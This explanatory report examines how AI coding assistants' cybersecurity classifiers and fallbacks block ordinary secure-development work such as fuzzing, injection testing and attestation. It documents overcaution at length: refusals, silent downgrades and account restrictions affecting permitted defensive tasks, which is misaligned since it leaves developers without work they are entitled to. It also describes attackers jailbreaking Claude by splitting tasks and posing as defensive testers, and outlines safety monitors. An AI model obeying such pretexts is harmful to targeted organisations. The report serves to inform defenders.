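# How AI Cybersecurity Restrictions Block Ordinary Secure Coding Work

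## Secure development work and AI restrictions on cybersecurity topics

AI coding assistants write, test and repair software. The companies behind the most capable ones, including OpenAI (maker of Codex) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), restrict help with cybersecurity because it could also help someone break into a computer system. But security is also part of ordinary programming, since anyone who writes software for strangers to use has to make it hard to attack. Requests for this work sometimes run into the restrictions.

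Suppose a developer maintains a parser that reads image files and turns them into data a program can use. Some of the images people open with it will be damaged, occasionally on purpose. The developer therefore asks an AI assistant to write a test that feeds the parser thousands of malformed images and records which ones crash it. The assistant begins, then stops and shows a notice about cybersecurity risk instead of the test.

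The example is hypothetical but close to what users report. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists writing such a test among the tasks that have triggered warnings in Codex CLI, the terminal version of OpenAI's assistant. An earlier piece, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), adds parsing binary file formats and writing security tests. Both draw on complaints that users filed on Codex's public bug tracker, which are evidence that such blocks happen but don't show how often.

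The companies' rules do not obviously forbid the request, either. Anthropic's usage policy leaves room for security testing on systems the user owns or operates, and a developer testing their own parser on their own machine is a very clear case of that. The developer has met a collateral refusal, which is an assistant's failure to help with legitimate defensive work because of a restriction aimed at attackers.

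### Four kinds of secure development work

Secure development work is ordinary engineering that makes software harder to attack. Common kinds include memory safety, input validation, fuzzing and attestation, and in each the developer works with some of the same things an attacker does.

Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only the memory it should. Programs in C, an old language that still underlies most operating systems, give no such guarantee. The two lines below are alternative ways to store a name in C:

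```c
char name[16]; strcpy(name, input);                       /* unsafe */
char name[16]; snprintf(name, sizeof name, "%s", input);  /* safe   */
```

The unsafe line sets aside sixteen bytes and then copies the input into them until it reaches a zero byte. A long input overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address the program will jump to when the current function ends. This is a buffer overflow, and someone who chooses the extra bytes carefully can sometimes take over the program. The safe line stops copying when the sixteen bytes are full. A more thorough fix is to port the code to Rust, where an out-of-range write stops the program instead of corrupting its memory, except in code explicitly marked as unsafe. Knowing which inputs overflow the buffer and what they overwrite helps with either fix, and an attacker planning to use the flaw starts from the same information.

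Input validation is the checking and safe handling of whatever arrives from outside. Here a program looks up a user in a database:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")  # unsafe
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))      # safe
```

The unsafe version pastes whatever the visitor typed into a command in SQL, the language of databases. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the command's condition true for every row, so the database returns every user's record. Programmers call this SQL injection. The safe version, a parameterised query, sends the command and the input separately, which makes the database treat the input as a plain value whatever characters it contains. To test the repair, the developer has to enter the hostile string and confirm that it fails.

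Fuzzing automates the search for hostile inputs. The developer writes a harness, a few lines that connect the code under test to a fuzzer, which is a program that generates inputs:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_image(data, size); return 0; }
```

The fuzzer starts with some valid images, alters them by flipping bits or cutting and splicing data, and calls the harness with each result, often thousands of times a second. It keeps the variants that reach parts of the parser no earlier input had reached, and mutates those further. When the parser crashes, the fuzzer saves the file that caused the crash. The developer who wanted a test for malformed images was asking for this kind of harness. A successful run produces a file that reliably breaks the program. The developer can use that file as a bug report, but it can also be the first step towards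 an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to make software do what its owner did not allow.

Attestation is proof of what code a device runs, or of how somebody built a piece of software. In outline, a device makes a signed report and a server checks it:

```
report  = sign(device_key, [hash(bootloader), hash(kernel), nonce])
trusted = verify(public_key, report, [good_bootloader, good_kernel, nonce])
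```

The hashes are short fingerprints of the programs that start one after another when the device powers on, known as the boot chain. The nonce is a new random number that the server picks each time, so that a compromised device cannot resend a report from before it was compromised. Signed build records apply the same idea to software delivered to customers. The build server signs a statement of the source code and steps that produced a program, and the customer checks the signature before installing the program.

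Setting this up involves generating secret keys, writing firmware to circuit boards, and burning key fingerprints into eFuses, memory cells that a chip can write only once. The developer should then tamper with the boot code, as an intruder would, to see whether the check detects the change. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), a page by an independent user, yurukusa, lists reports of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, blocking firmware flashing, eFuse provisioning, and users' efforts to harden their own software.

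### Dual use

Crashes, hostile strings, keys and boot chains are dual use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. The two groups often word their requests identically. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities. The user may be a developer checking the code before release or an intruder who has just stolen it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a defender's question about how a persistence mechanism works. Such a mechanism keeps an intruder in a system after a restart. A defender who wants to remove it would ask in the same words as an attacker who wants to install it.

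Defenders also write exploits, or code close to them. A suspected flaw may be harmless, and the surest way to find out is to try exploiting it. OpenAI's security-review tool, Codex Security, can produce working demonstrations of the flaws it finds, as evidence for the team repairing them. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tested Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic has limited to selected organisations, on its own live code. The model chained minor bugs together and wrote code to test whether an attacker could use them. Mozilla used a preview of the same model to identify 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and then fixed them. An attacker who had the same list before the fixes could have done a good deal of damage.

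The distinction between benign and dangerous work is real but hard to draw. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos model with stronger safeguards. For Fable 5, the company classifies secure coding, debugging and translation into safer languages as benign, and exploit development as high-risk. Most of the work in the four examples above is work the company means to allow.

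Topic-level restrictions cause trouble because they react to a request's subject rather than to what the answer would enable. Matt Suiche, a security industry veteran, believed Fable 5 had such a restriction. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, he complained that the system treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and downgraded the user to a weaker model. As an outsider judging from the system's behaviour, he guessed that it relied on keywords. Anthropic says it trains the system to distinguish between kinds of use. The two accounts are compatible, since a filter designed to distinguish uses can still rely heavily on vocabulary.

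### What a developer may meet

Collateral refusal takes several forms, and the developer cannot always tell which has occurred. A refusal in the strict sense comes from the main model itself. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and acknowledges that its safeguards may also affect developers doing security work. Campbell and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, which simply decline, from soft refusals, which include an explanation or a suggestion to consult a professional.

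They also count vague help as a kind of refusal, in which the model answers in generalities that leave out what the user needed to act. This kind is probably the easiest to miss, because no notice appears and a developer who does not know the subject well may take the answer for the best the model can do.

A classifier, a smaller AI system separate from the main model, screens the exchange and can block the main model's reply. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block from April 2026, when Helton asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, the scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically at set moments. Helton received an error message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. It included a form for requesting an adjustment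 and advice to edit the message, start a new session or, if the refusals continued, switch to an older model. According to OpenAI's help page, its users see a shorter notice, "This content can't be shown", sometimes after a delay for additional safety checks.

Sometimes a less capable model answers the blocked request instead, which is called a fallback. Fable 5 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8. In June 2026, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that this happened silently at the start of practically every session, even when the input was a greeting. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* took its headline from that kind of complaint. At the end of that month, Anthropic committed to notifying users of every fallback. OpenAI currently lets Codex users choose whether to wait for the check to finish or retry with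 a faster, weaker model.

The most disruptive outcome is a restriction on the account. After a run of requests that its systems flag as risky, OpenAI may temporarily apply the extra checks to everything the user asks of certain models, including questions unrelated to security. The rules are harsher for companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that the company may temporarily revoke access to the model, and that a customer who has not given each end user a separate identifier may lose access for the whole organisation. One engineer's fuzzing could therefore, in principle, cut off colleagues who do no security work.

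### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a legitimate request that a filter stops, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that an assistant blocks or refuses, which is easy to confuse with the share of blocks that are mistaken. When attackers are rare, it is normal for most blocks to be mistaken even if the false positive rate is low. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 legitimate requests and 10 harmful ones, and stops 50 of the legitimate requests and 9 of the harmful ones. Its false positive rate is 5 per cent and it misses one harmful request in ten, but 50 of its 59 blocks, or about 85 per cent, are mistaken.

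AI developers can knowingly block more harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A new classifier, added before the model's return in July 2026, flags harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging, so the company's decision to accept some mistaken refusals affects users doing ordinary work.

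Checking users' credentials does not eliminate mistaken blocks either. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for looser limits, but its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* warns that even approved users may find legitimate work blocked.

### Why companies restrict cyber help

Real attacks support the case for restrictions. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign carried out largely with Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published two months later, attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group working for the Chinese state. The attackers targeted roughly thirty organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a small number of them.

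Human operators chose the targets and built a framework that used Claude Code. Claude surveyed the victims' systems, identified the most valuable databases, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote its own exploit code. It then collected passwords and extracted private data, which it sorted by intelligence value. Anthropic, which makes Claude and had the logs, estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing credentials.

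The attackers got Claude to cooperate by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent and by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. An honest developer who wanted to test a parser would offer much the same explanation. After the campaign, AI companies had good reason to give such explanations less weight, and Anthropic responded by expanding its detection and building better classifiers. OpenAI has moved in the same direction as its models have improved. It now rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as "High" and GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale, and it adds automated safeguards for models with either rating in its API.

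A great deal of programming is now done with these assistants. The Register reported an estimated 18 to 30 million Claude users worldwide, though not all of them are programmers. The quality of the code has risen quickly, but its security has improved much less. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of four leading models on 200 programming tasks. The newest models produced working code 83 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 44 to 61 per cent for an earlier generation, but only 24 to 36 per cent of the answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task tested for. Checkmarx, which sells security software, paid for the study, though Checkmarx says it did not influence the design or conclusions. The tasks deliberately target known weaknesses, so everyday code may be more secure.

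Even so, much of the code that assistants write will need securing afterwards, and the obvious tool for that is the assistant that wrote it. In June 2026, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks fixes for code vulnerabilities*, a summary of user complaints by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Claude was finding vulnerabilities in code it had just written, but the safeguards were stopping the session before it could fix them.

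## What the written rules allow and block

In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. It intends to allow "fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities." By that standard, the fixes that users complained were blocked in June should have been allowed. Many other secure development tasks are harder to classify because the published rules either omit them or conflict on how to treat them.

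Anthropic's customers are subject to two sets of rules. The *Usage Policy*, which every user accepts, is based on authorisation, so it allows people to test their own systems. The classifiers follow separate rules, which are based mostly on the activity and apply whether or not the user has permission. A developer can therefore comply fully with the policy and still get blocked. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, but the error message Helton received in April said that the request appeared to violate the policy.

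### Anthropic's four categories

The July list sorts cybersecurity work into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

Anthropic calls the most dangerous category "prohibited use." It includes ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software, and writing or even debugging malware. These activities help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection, but blocks them anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

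High-risk dual use covers the everyday work of security professionals, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's consent to find its weak points), developing exploits, bypassing a login, and turning limited access to a machine into full control of it. Anthropic accepts that only context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose authority, separates legitimate cases from harmful ones. For Fable 5, it expects to block this work for everyone until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

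Low-risk dual use tends to be defensive. Anthropic gives only a few examples: gathering information from public sources, scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols for research, and identifying vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already identify. The company is not very worried about this category and expects to allow many such requests, but it knowingly blocks "a large fraction" of them as part of the safety margin.

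The benign category is the longest and covers most of a programmer's ordinary work. It includes secure coding, debugging and translating code into more secure languages. It also includes installing patches, configuring firewalls, reading logs, responding to a break-in, taking malware apart to see how it works, and asking about historical vulnerabilities. When a classifier blocks one of these, Anthropic regards the block as a probable false positive.

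Anthropic calls it benign to fix a vulnerability that is simple or that someone has already identified. The benign list does not include fixing a complex flaw that nobody has yet identified. But developers often ask for a repair before they know what is broken. "Make this parser safe against malformed files" is a request to find flaws and then fix them. Finding a flaw is low-risk dual use if other models could have found it too, and high-risk if they couldn't. This request can therefore fall into three of the four categories, depending on what is in the parser.

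### The high-uplift rule

Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from making "high-uplift" discoveries, meaning vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find. It also describes these as very complex flaws that usually only top security experts can identify. If many available models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix it too. It cites a long-held view in the security community that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and disclose them responsibly.

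The rule is a reasonable statement of what Anthropic fears, since an attacker gains little from Fable 5 if a rival product would have given the same answer. But it is hard to apply to a request because it concerns what the search will find. A developer who asks for a check of an image parser doesn't know that yet, and would use the same words whether the parser had a missing length check or a subtle flaw that expert reviewers had missed for fifteen years.

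A classifier would do only slightly better. Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer partway through, so one could in principle wait until the model began to describe a flaw. It would then have to judge, without any evidence in the conversation, whether another company's model would have found the same flaw.

Even Anthropic has had to run tests to tell whether a finding is high-uplift. Before it redeployed Fable 5, it reviewed a report of a technique that had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. To learn whether this was a serious breach, Anthropic tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had to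 compare several models to establish that the findings were not high-uplift, whereas a filter has to allow or block a request while the developer waits.

The answer also changes with time. In a draft scheme for grading jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), Anthropic imagines a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used logging library. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but Anthropic would score it at zero today because every scanner detects it. By the same logic, some vulnerabilities should leave the blocked category each time a rival releases a new model, so Anthropic would have to keep measuring what its competitors' models can find.

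Figures from November 2026 give a rough idea of how much vulnerability finding the rule is aimed at. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the restricted counterpart of the newest public version, Fable 5.2, on 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, rediscovered 81.3 per cent. Opus must therefore have missed at least 9 per cent of what Mythos found in that test. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried.

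If one in six is typical, five of every six bugs the strongest model finds are ones another leading model could have found, and the rule is meant to allow most of those discoveries. Blocking every search would prevent about five permitted discoveries for each high-uplift one, while blocking none would let the high-uplift one through. Reading the requests more carefully can't do much to separate them, because all six may look identical.

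A developer can partly get around the difficulty by first scanning the code with a less capable model. Any flaw that model finds is, more or less by definition, one that another widely available model can find. It is also "already identified", so Fable 5 should be willing to fix it. This doesn't help with the flaws the weaker model misses, which are the ones the developer would most want the stronger model for.

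### Source code and compiled code

Anthropic sets different limits for its Opus models, which sit a tier below Fable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users of Opus 5 and 5.5 can scan source code for vulnerabilities, sort through security issues and build secure code. Requests to generate exploits, do penetration testing or scan binaries for vulnerabilities may fall back to the older Opus 4.8.

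Source code is the text that programmers write. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs, and discards most of the names, comments and structure. Finding a flaw in a binary takes more skill than finding it in source code, though a capable model can do both.

The distinction is clearer than the high-uplift rule because everyone can see in advance which side a request falls on. Anthropic does not explain there why it chose this distinction. The most likely reason is that having the source code suggests ownership. A company has the source code of its own products, while an outsider who wants to attack them often has only the version that customers install.

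Access to source code is an unreliable test of ownership. Anyone can download the source of Linux or Firefox, so the test doesn't stop an attacker who targets open-source software. Many honest developers would fail it for libraries that a supplier delivers only in compiled form, even though they depend on those libraries and have good reason to check them. Developers of firmware and embedded devices are especially likely to be in this position.

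The effect of a fallback depends on the task. In July 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models blocked two categories, prohibited use and high-risk dual use, and gave exploiting vulnerabilities as an example of the second. A request for an exploit may therefore fall back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 and be blocked again. Binary scanning was not among the examples, so a developer checking a compiled library has a better chance of getting an answer, though from an older model.

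### Changes since July

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November. Their rules are close to the July list. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists exploits, malware and attack tooling as the cybersecurity requests that should fall back to another model. It says the models can help with routine security tasks, but users "should expect high fallback rates". Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation and sends those requests to Opus 4.8.

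Far more changed in practice, and almost none of it showed in the written rules. With Fable 5.1, some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. The two figures rest on different measures, so they can't be multiplied together. Anthropic considers the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as robust as those on its predecessor. If that is right, most of the blocks that disappeared had not been preventing anything dangerous.

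Anthropic's newer text on malware analysis is also harder to reconcile with its older text. In July 2026, the company classed reverse engineering of malware as benign. In October, *Cyber Verification Program*, its help page about verified access for security professionals, said anyone may use its generally available models for secure code review, patching known issues and "finding vulnerabilities in your own source code". The page warned that classifiers might interrupt other work, such as malware analysis or checking whether an exploit functions. Anthropic now offers verified access for malware analysis.

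A later version of the same page, which covers the November models, has a shorter list of everyday work. Anthropic now lists reviewing code, patching known issues and sorting through security alerts, but no longer lists finding vulnerabilities in one's own code. The change may be only editorial, since the rules for Opus 5 and 5.5 still allow source scanning. But a developer who read only the newer page could reasonably wonder whether scanning their own code for vulnerabilities was still allowed.

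### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that it is hard to tell a user's intent from a request, and gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous one. It therefore makes permission for much cybersecurity work depend on whether it has verified the user. Some conduct is prohibited even for users with trusted access, including stealing data, creating malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

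OpenAI's most detailed breakdown by activity is for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. All users can use that model for secure code review, patching, threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system) and general defensive work. Verified defenders can also use it to analyse malware and validate vulnerabilities and patches. Exploit development, penetration testing and red teaming (simulating an attack on an organisation) require a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with stricter verification.

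OpenAI's breakdown describes what each level of access is for, whereas Anthropic's July list describes what its classifiers should stop. OpenAI may still allow other users to do some of the activities it assigns to verified users, so a developer without verified access can't tell from the breakdown whether a request will fail or is only more likely to fail.

The two companies also disagree about particular activities, such as threat hunting, which means searching one's own network for undetected intruders. Anthropic calls it benign. OpenAI's breakdown puts it at the most restricted level, alongside red teaming and exploit development, even though OpenAI counts it as a defensive operation elsewhere on the same page.

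OpenAI's rules for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are broadly similar. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version does secure code review and patching but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that demonstrate a flaw. Since November, approved users have also had access to a specialised model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to look for exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real, while staying within the limits of the researcher's assignment.

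Astra also introduced restrictions that depend on the user. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse more, and across a broader range of dual-use requests, when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. Two developers can therefore send the same request and get different answers. The overview does not list which activities become off limits after a flag, so a flagged developer has no written rule to consult.

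Neither company has written a topic-level restriction. Anthropic says it does not intend to block everything related to cybersecurity, and most of its examples are activities. It comes closest to restricting a topic when it treats security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems as high-risk whatever their purpose. The high-uplift rule depends on the result, and OpenAI's rules depend partly on the user. But Anthropic also writes that, because of the safety margin, a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get past Fable 5's classifiers. Developers therefore have to make it clear that any security-related request is safe, which can have much the same effect as a topic-level restriction.

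### Six tasks under the written rules

The table below applies these texts to six tasks. It assumes the developer owns the software, has no verified access and has not been flagged. The OpenAI column combines the GPT-5.5 breakdown with what is known of GPT-6 Astra. "Not named" means the company's text gives no direct answer, so the entry then lists the closest rule.

| Task | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | OpenAI |
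|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a known overflow | Benign | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing a fuzz harness | Not named. Secure coding (benign) or vulnerability finding (low-risk, often blocked) | Not named. Close to source scanning, which is allowed | Not named. Close to code scanning, which is allowed |
| Reproducing a crash to prove a fix | Unclear. Debugging (benign) or exploit development (high-risk) | Unclear. Secure coding (allowed) or exploit validation (may be blocked) | Conflicting. Validating findings is ordinary development, but validating patches is for verified users |
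| Testing a login form with injection strings | Unclear. Secure coding (benign) or penetration testing (high-risk) | Unclear. Secure coding (allowed) or penetration testing (falls back) | Unclear. Scanning a test environment (allowed) or penetration testing (specialised access) |
| Provisioning secure-boot keys | Not named. Probably benign | Not named. Resembles nothing on the fallback list | Not named |
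| Analysing a compiled dependency | Depends on what the analysis finds | Falls back if the aim is to find vulnerabilities | Reverse engineering is for specialised access |

The known overflow is the only case that both companies clearly allow. Their rules fit this case best because somebody has already found the flaw and the developer only wants to fix it.

Anthropic's July text mentions fuzzers only once, among the tools that attackers may already have, which is surprising given how common fuzzing is. The mention helps the developer a little. If a fuzzer counts as an existing tool, then other tools can already find the flaws it finds, which makes the search low-risk rather than high-risk. But Anthropic knowingly blocks a large share of low-risk requests. A developer would do better to describe the fuzzing harness as test code, which it is, because secure coding is benign.

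For the crash, suppose a fuzzer has saved a file that makes the parser write outside its memory. The developer changes the code, then wants to run the file on both versions to show that only the old one crashes. Programmers call this debugging, but many exploits also begin with an input that corrupts memory, and Anthropic specifically includes "memory-corruption work" under exploit development. The July text does not specify when a crashing file becomes an exploit. A sensible reading is that it becomes one when someone shapes it to take control of the program, which the developer has no need to do.

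OpenAI's treatment of the same task is odder. Its default access covers secure development work, including "security finding validation", but it reserves "patch validation" for verified users. Running the crashing file against the repaired parser is patch validation in the ordinary sense. Taken literally, these rules let anyone write a security patch but let only vetted users check that it works. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, but it is what a developer who looked up the task would find.

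How the rules treat a test of the login form depends a lot on how the developer words the request. One developer might ask for an automated test that submits `' OR '1'='1` as a username and confirms that the form rejects it. Another might ask the assistant to try to get into a test copy of the site without a password. Both requests can involve the same string, form and purpose, but the first resembles secure coding and the second resembles the authentication bypasses that Anthropic lists as high-risk. Ownership of the site decides whether the test is allowed under the usage policy, but not under the July list.

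Neither company's text mentions setting up secure-boot keys. Anthropic's benign category includes general IT administration and defensive configuration, which are close enough that the main task should be allowed. The tampering test at the end is less certain, because the prohibited category includes bootkits, malware that loads before the operating system. A description of deliberately broken boot code on one's own circuit board may use most of the same words as a description of a bootkit, even though the code isn't malware.

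The compiled dependency shows the largest differences between the three columns. Say a supplier delivers a video library as a binary and the developer wants to know whether it is safe to ship. Opus 5.5 may pass the request to an older model because of the file format alone. Anthropic's July list for Fable 5 has no separate rule for binaries, so Fable 5's help depends on whether the flaws turn out to be high-uplift, which the developer can't know. OpenAI lists reverse engineering (reconstructing what a compiled program does) among the tasks for which defenders may need specialised access. A developer who suspected the library of being malware would have a stronger claim to Fable 5's help under the July list, because Anthropic classes reverse engineering of malware as benign.

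## How a request gets blocked during a coding session

Companies enforce many of their written rules through classifiers, which check much more text than the developer types. Suppose a fuzzer has saved a file that crashes a developer's image parser. The developer opens Claude Code, picks Opus 5.5 and types a message that doesn't mention security: "The tests fail on this file. Find out why and fix it."

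Claude Code then works in a loop. It opens the parser's source files, runs the tests, reads the output and chooses its next step based on what it finds. The output may include a "heap-buffer-overflow" error and the memory addresses involved. If the assistant searches the web for that error, it may find a researcher's account of a similar bug with a sample exploit. The developer has typed only twelve words, but after a few minutes the conversation may also contain a memory error and someone else's attack code.

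According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers on Opus 5 and 5.5 run on every user request and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results, notes from earlier conversations, and material from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as a company's document store. They also cover test output, since the model reads it. A developer can therefore trigger a fallback with text they have never seen.

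Having the classifier check files as well as the typed message is a sensible defence, because an attacker could otherwise put harmful instructions in a file and type "do what the file says". But it can also block ordinary work on projects that contain dangerous-looking material, such as a folder of crashing inputs from a fuzzer.

### Blocks before and during the answer

The classifier can block a response before Claude starts writing or partway through. In the parser example, the exploit on the web page might trigger a block before Claude writes anything. If it doesn't, Claude might start writing a small program to reproduce the crash, and the classifier might cut it off because the program deliberately writes outside its memory.

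By default, Anthropic's apps and Claude Code automatically rerun a blocked request on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation, show a notice and label the new answer with the model that produced it. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the developer switches back, so a developer who misses the notice could keep using the older model for hours. If developers turn automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

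Software that calls Claude through the API, the interface for other programs, gets no fallback unless its developers have set one up. Without one, Anthropic returns a stop reason, a short code indicating why the answer ended. The response has status 200, the web's standard code for success, so a program that checks only the status would mistake a blocked request for a finished one. For example, a company that has Claude review every code change automatically could merge a change that Claude never reviewed.

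Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cybersecurity classifiers block legitimate requests more often than its classifiers for biology, frontier language model development, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output in those three areas, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It limits the charge to them because their false positive rates were the lowest as of September 2026. A request blocked for cybersecurity before any output is free. When a block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text already received.

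### Why a flagged passage triggers again

A language model doesn't retain earlier turns, so the program resends the earlier conversation with each new message. If that conversation includes the sample exploit, the classifier checks the exploit again, even when the new message only asks Claude to rename a variable. Anthropic warns that a developer who switches back to Opus 5.5 may fall back again for this reason, and says that editing the previous message often helps.

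Editing works when the developer typed the passage that triggered the block. It helps less when the passage came from a test log or source file, because the assistant will probably read the same text again as soon as it returns to the bug. Starting a new session clears the old conversation, including all of the assistant's analysis of the code, and the passage can still come back through a file or a saved note.

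Long sessions also give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If each of 50 checks had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 40 per cent of legitimate sessions would have at least one. Real checks are not independent because they repeatedly cover the same text, so most sessions probably have no false alarms and a few have several.

### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI introduced its version in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate a cyberattack (Fortune, 2026), but it added automated monitors as a precaution.

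When a monitor flagged a request, Codex sent it to the older GPT-5.2, as Vaughan describes. The user saw a notice, and the API's logs recorded which model had answered. GPT-5.2 was worse at programming and stricter about security, so a developer could lose the better model and then get a refusal from its replacement. After repeated flags, the account was restricted, and Codex rerouted all the user's requests until the user obtained trusted access or the restriction expired.

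With GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced most of the automatic rerouting with a choice between waiting for a check and retrying on GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model that doesn't use these checks. OpenAI says Codex won't switch to Luna silently. When the checks apply to a whole account, new activity that looks risky extends how long they last. A developer who spends two weeks fixing memory bugs could plausibly keep extending the checks by continuing the work that triggered them.

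When OpenAI suspends a customer's API access, the suspension lasts seven days, though the customer can appeal sooner. During the suspension, requests return an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which is harder to overlook than Anthropic's stop reason. OpenAI also checks individual requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, probably because it can't go back and review conversations it hasn't stored. For these customers, the error may arrive in the middle of an answer.

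#### The GPT-6 models

GPT-6 Astra has several layers of checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that scans every conversation for content about cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. If it finds any, the classifier sends the conversation to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to identify what kind of threat a response might pose and to block high-risk responses. For users without trusted access, the safety reasoner blocks help with activities such as searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale and chaining exploits together.

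The fast classifier filters by topic and only sends conversations for closer inspection. The safety reasoner then decides whether to block them. A request from the developer with the crashing parser would very likely reach the safety reasoner and should normally get past it.

In higher-risk cases, OpenAI also monitors Astra's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. If a pattern in them suggests that harmful text is about to follow, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check. The developer would see the answer stop mid-sentence, then resume if the check finds the content harmless.

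Whether a request gets blocked depends more on the developer's account than it used to. Once a user is flagged, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work it would otherwise allow. Signs of risk include repeated attempts to chain exploits or research vulnerabilities at scale, and a legitimate audit of a large codebase could look similar. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field with so much dual-use work, and acknowledges that it may flag valuable defensive work.

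Some interruptions come from checks on the AI's behavior, not from suspicion of the user. A misalignment monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, for instance by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. In Codex, the monitor may pause the task so the developer can review what happened. Through the API, the task stops. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, that its checks could interrupt long-running tasks and work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. It expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

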